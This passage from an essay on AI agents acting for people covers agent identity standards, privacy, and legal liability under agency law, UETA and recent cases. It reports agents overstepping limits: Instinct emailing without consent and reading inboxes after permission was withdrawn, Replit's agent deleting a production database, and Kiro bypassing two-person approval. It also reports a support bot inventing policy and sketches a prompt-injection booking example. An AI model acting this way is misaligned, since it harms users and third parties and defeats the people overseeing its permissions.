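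Registration makes more sense for agents that move large sums than for agents that book rooms. It also works only to the extent that services refuse unregistered agents, and a service that wants customers has little reason to refuse them. The EU's register of high-risk AI systems is a loose precedent, but Blycha and colleagues accept that it probably misses most agents. Their own design relies on open protocols developed and overseen by a company, Nooriam. They also concede that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of registration.

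### Inherited access and privacy

In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". If Alice can read a page without giving her name, her agent should be able to do the same, and if she pays for a subscription, her agent should be able to use it. They argue that requiring agents to prove their full identity would create friction and threaten privacy. Perplexity has similarly compared agents with human assistants to justify ignoring websites' instructions to bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

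Bandara and colleagues would let the user stay anonymous, but they want every request to identify the AI system making it and state the request's purpose, with a signature to discourage lies. The website would then know about the agent but not the user, the reverse of what it learns from an impersonation token.

That seems right for reading public pages, where the site never needed Alice's name, but it settles less about the booking. A venue that charges for cancellations needs somebody to charge. Alice would have had to give her name if she had booked the room herself, so an agent that inherits her access also inherits that obligation.

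An identifier for the agent can also expose the user indirectly. If Alice's agent uses the same identifier at a clinic, a law firm and a rival employer, anyone who can compare the three logs may work out a good deal about her without seeing her name. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identification implies for the people behind the agents, and whether we know why we want it. South sees a deep tension here because the records needed for an audit also make tracking possible.

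There are partial remedies. RFC 8693 advises issuers to include as little data as necessary. It also allows a pseudonym for the user, though that would not meet the European Commission's guideline on naming the user when an agent deals with a person. Cryptographic methods can let an agent hide its identity while proving, for instance, that it has permission to see a medical record, but South warns that they are hard to fit into existing standards.

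### Standards in 2026

The basic parts exist, but the agreements on how to use them for agents were still drafts in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, Web Bot Auth became a working-group draft, a step towards a standard, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft is titled *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

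Delegation tokens are at an earlier stage. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal from April, that RFC 8693 defines the "act" field but no specification sets out a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. Systems therefore represent actors inconsistently, and a service that understands one company's delegation tokens may not recognise the agent in another's.

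Flanagan reports that several groups at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco discussed identifying agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had developed only general principles, which Booth (2026) set out in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Flanagan counts at least eight organisations working on some part of AI standards, though she finds less duplication than one might expect between the W3C, which sets web standards, and the IETF. According to Blycha and colleagues, no national digital identity scheme in force covers AI agents.

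### Readers and approval

Even if Alice's agent uses a delegation token to reply to the newcomer and the mail server logs both Alice and the agent, the newcomer still sees a message from Alice, because RFC 8693 governs only what servers exchange.

Proof of identity also does not show that Alice approved what the agent did. The delegation token shows that the agent had permission to make bookings for Alice, but not that she wanted this room on this day. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes how identity companies and industry groups are trying to solve this problem with human approval layers.

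Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, tries to record approval separately. Alice's instruction, for example to book a room for ten people on Tuesday for under £200, becomes a signed "intent mandate". If she then approves the room the agent finds, her approval produces a signed "cart mandate", which is much better evidence than a token. But for tasks she has authorised in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets her conditions exactly. In that case, the record proves that she approved the conditions, but not that she would have approved the room.

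Asking Alice for approval every time would fix that in theory, but South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Alice might then approve a request without reading it, just as she sent the reply without reading it, and her signature would prove only that she pressed the button.

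## Who answers for what an agent does in a person's name

Suppose Alice's agent books a venue, nobody turns up, and the venue wants its cancellation fee. Whether Alice owes the fee depends on whether the booking binds her. If the agent had instead emailed a false rumour about the venue to all her contacts, there would be no agreement, and the dispute would be over who pays for the harm. Blame is a separate matter, since Alice may owe the fee even if no sensible person would blame her for the booking.

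US law offers the most guidance on whether the booking binds her. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the common-law rules on people who act for others. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA, 1999), which every state except New York has enacted, covers contracts that people make through software.

### Whether the agent's agreement binds the user

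One can argue that Alice owes the fee because she gave the agent her account, the venue reasonably took a message from that account as hers, and the law protects people who rely on an appearance that someone else has created. Each step holds in ordinary cases but fails in some others.

In agency law, the principal is the person an agent acts for. An agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to. Software arguably has no beliefs, so a court would more likely ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood from the user's instructions and settings. The settings can be good evidence. Anthropic's Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without approval if the user enables this, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential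 Risks*. A user who has turned that on can hardly deny that she let Claude send mail, but she has not thereby authorised everything it could do from her account, such as selling her car.

If the agent lacks actual authority, apparent authority may still bind Alice. The third party must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and something Alice did must have led to that belief. Letting the agent write from her account would probably be enough for a room booking. But a buyer offered her car at a tenth of its value ought to suspect something is wrong.

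Impersonation fits the doctrine of apparent authority badly, because the doctrine presupposes a third party who knows that somebody is acting for Alice, and a person who mistakes the agent for Alice thinks they are dealing with her directly. Alice would probably still be bound by the contract, since courts generally read a contractual message as a reasonable recipient would. The Restatement also has a rule of estoppel, which makes a person liable if she carelessly let others believe that a transaction was hers and they relied on that belief to their detriment.

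The law doesn't protect all reasonable reliance, however. If a thief steals Alice's password and books a room, she ordinarily owes nothing, because she did nothing to create the appearance of authority. A hijacked agent falls somewhere between the thief and an authorized agent. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on a technology blog, gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest hotel room, while text on the booking page tells the agent that the user has changed his mind and wants a big suite. If the hotel planted the text, it can't claim to have relied on the booking innocently. If a stranger planted it, the user and the hotel are both innocent, and one of them must bear the loss. The user chose to use the agent, which counts against him, but the law here is far from settled.

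Alice can also accept a deal after it is made. If she learns that a venue was booked without her authority and holds her meeting there anyway, she has ratified the booking, and it binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. She generally has to know the material facts, so glancing at a notification would not be enough. Pressing "send" on an unread draft is different because it happens before there is a deal, and the law normally holds people to documents they sign without reading.

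### The objection that software cannot be an agent

In law, an agent is a person, and software is not a person. According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is an instrument of whoever uses it. Someone in Alice's position might conclude that the rules on authority do not apply and that she owes nothing.

But if the program is her instrument, its messages are hers, much as a letter from her typewriter would be. UETA takes this view. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, these programs can form contracts with each other or with a person, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The official comments call the electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it.

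Alice may be worse off with a tool than with a human assistant. If an assistant exceeds his instructions and nothing made his authority look real, the deal does not bind her. "I never told it to do that" is a weaker defense when a tool makes the mistake. UETA lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel in some circumstances, if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The act gives no similar right to a user whose own agent makes the error.

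Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, which sometimes releases a party who made a mistake that the other side knew about. With software, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but much less well for an agent that composes its own offers, since neither Alice nor anyone at the developer had that particular offer in mind. The UETA drafters' comments leave courts room to reinterpret the definition if programs become more autonomous.

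### Whether Alice knows what her agent has read

Under a rule of agency law that seems well suited to AI agents, what an agent learns usually counts as known to the principal. This is partly because people could otherwise avoid inconvenient news by having someone else receive it. If a client told Alice's human secretary that it was leaving, Alice could not normally claim in a dispute with that client that she didn't know.

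The rule has little effect in Microsoft's version of the example, because it governs a principal's legal relations with outsiders and the newcomer is a colleague. It matters more in a variant where the other party is a client whose contract renews every year unless the client gives notice by Friday. On Thursday the client emails Alice to say that it will not renew, and suggests a meeting to wind things up. Her agent replies that Tuesday at three would suit. Has the client given notice in time?

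The client can point out that its message reached the mailbox Alice uses for business. Under section 15 of UETA, a message generally counts as received once it enters that system in a readable form, even if no individual is aware of it. A formal notice is also effective if the sender gives it to an agent who appears to have authority to receive it, and a reply under Alice's own name creates a very strong appearance of that authority. It would be unreasonable to leave the client worse off because Alice had automated her mail.

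Alice can answer that receiving a message is not the same as knowing what it says. The Restatement imputes to her only facts that are material to the agent's duties, and this agent's duties are limited to managing her diary. If a human clerk who only filled calendar slots read such news, it might not be imputed to her either. If a secretary read it, it would be, because passing on information is part of a secretary's job. The rule also assumes that the agent can know a fact and report it, and it is doubtful whether software knows anything in the sense courts have had in mind.

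The client seems to have the better case on formal notice, because it only has to show that the message arrived. Alice has the better case with a passing remark like the newcomer's. The rule only determines who loses the argument afterwards, and it doesn't save the client relationship in either version.

Disclosure would change these answers only if it described the agent's narrow task. A bare statement that an AI is replying might even help the client, who could argue that he treated it like a secretary. Describing the task as well would make his reliance much harder to defend, though he could still win if he had followed the contract's notice clause exactly.

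### Chatbots that misinformed customers

The best-known ruling on harm caused by an AI system's statements concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used it while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

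The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information, and that he lost money by relying on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

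This decision supports only limited conclusions. Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), told fellow lawyers that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small extension of earlier liability for pre-programmed tools. An airline also owes a clearer duty of care to customers it advises on its own website than Alice would owe her landlord in an email. But the decision shows the limits of disclosure as a defence, because it did not depend on Moffatt believing that the chatbot was human.

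Cursor's support agent "Sam" caused similar trouble in April 2025 by telling customers about a nonexistent policy that limited each subscription to one device. Some customers said they were cancelling. A co-founder apologised and said the company had refunded the customer who first complained and would label AI replies to support emails. No court ruled on the incident, so it adds little to the law, but it suggests that a business at risk of losing customers may accept responsibility before a court requires it to.

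### An assistant that exceeded its permission

Instinct, a personal assistant, sent emails without its users' consent during private testing and kept accessing their inboxes after they had withdrawn permission, according to the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*. The entry, an AI-generated summary of news coverage from August 2026, classes the episode as a hazard because no harm had been confirmed.

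If one of those emails had accepted an offer, the user might have to honour the deal, even though she had dismissed the assistant before it sent the email. The assistant had no actual authority, but it used her real account, which she had connected herself. Under the Restatement, withdrawing an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent is authorised. The recipient has no way to see that the user withdrew permission. It is fairer for the user to recover the loss from the developer, whose software kept acting after she dismissed it.

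### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose built-in assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account, began with a complaint about impersonation. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of trying to conceal the assistant by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued a few days later, alleging that the assistant "covertly poses as a human customer". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity had declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

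The Chrome label is weaker evidence of deceit than it sounds. Educated Guesswork explains that browsers routinely copy one another's identifiers, because websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's identifier contains parts of Firefox's and Safari's. This explains the label, but not the refusal to use a separate identifier after Amazon asked for one. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object, because an agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display.

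The courts have so far decided the case on hacking law. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that its Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

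How Comet works mattered a good deal. It runs on the user's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, and those servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. An agent that browses from its developer's own servers could fare differently. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on 10 September, the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider and left the August decision in place.

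If the assistant is a tool, the user is acting, and UETA treats contracts the same way. This view favors Perplexity more than its customers. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, but noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does.

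Amazon has since filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, on 21 September, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It had also begun to block Meta's Muse, which it accuses of not identifying itself while browsing. Muse users who tried to shop saw a notice that using an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they had agreed to. A shopper may therefore break her contract with Amazon because of a design choice by Meta.

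### Liability for the developer or for the user

That mismatch is a good argument for making developers pay. The developer decides how the agent identifies itself, tests the model, and chooses when the agent stops to ask for approval. It can also spread the cost of rare failures across all its customers. Alice can do none of this, and she may have no money to cover a third party's large loss.

A statute could make developers liable to third parties whenever an agent does something unintended. It is unclear whether such a rule would help Alice's firm, because her agent did what its makers designed it to do and the damage came from something it didn't do.

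Without a new statute, a developer will seldom have to pay for a lost client or a bad bargain. American courts often refuse damages in negligence and product cases when the loss is purely financial. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software, but only for death, injury, property damage and data loss.

The case for leaving liability with the user or the deploying business is that they choose the task and the accounts and decide whether a person checks the results. Wang and colleagues argue from their 695 incidents that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations, so a developer who had to pay for every failure would also pay for careless deployment. Developers would probably respond by restricting what agents may do, and those who publish models for anyone to download could not supervise their use at all. It is also somewhat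 fair to ask a person who keeps the profits from her agent's bargains to bear the losses.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Alice can be liable to the venue without bearing the loss in the end. The venue dealt with Alice's account and knows nothing about her software, so it makes sense for ordinary bookings to bind her. She could then claim against the developer if the agent had ignored her instructions. A large employer can write such a claim into its contract with the supplier, but a private user has to accept standard terms that usually limit what the supplier owes, so the case for legislation is much stronger for private users.

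### Blame

It is fair to blame someone only if they could have known better and acted otherwise. Software fits that description poorly, and the user often fits it only slightly better. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and he found out only afterwards. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The customers who lost the service had never dealt with the agent.

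In cases like these, and in that of the lost client, it is more useful to ask who gave the agent that much access than who failed to stop it. The newcomer made a mistake that almost anyone would have made, and Alice was using the system as she found it. Their employer chose that system and didn't arrange a notice to recipients or a way to pass on messages unrelated to meetings. The employer deserves most of the blame, and the developer deserves some if it sold the product with those settings as the default. Alice would have less of an excuse if it happened again.
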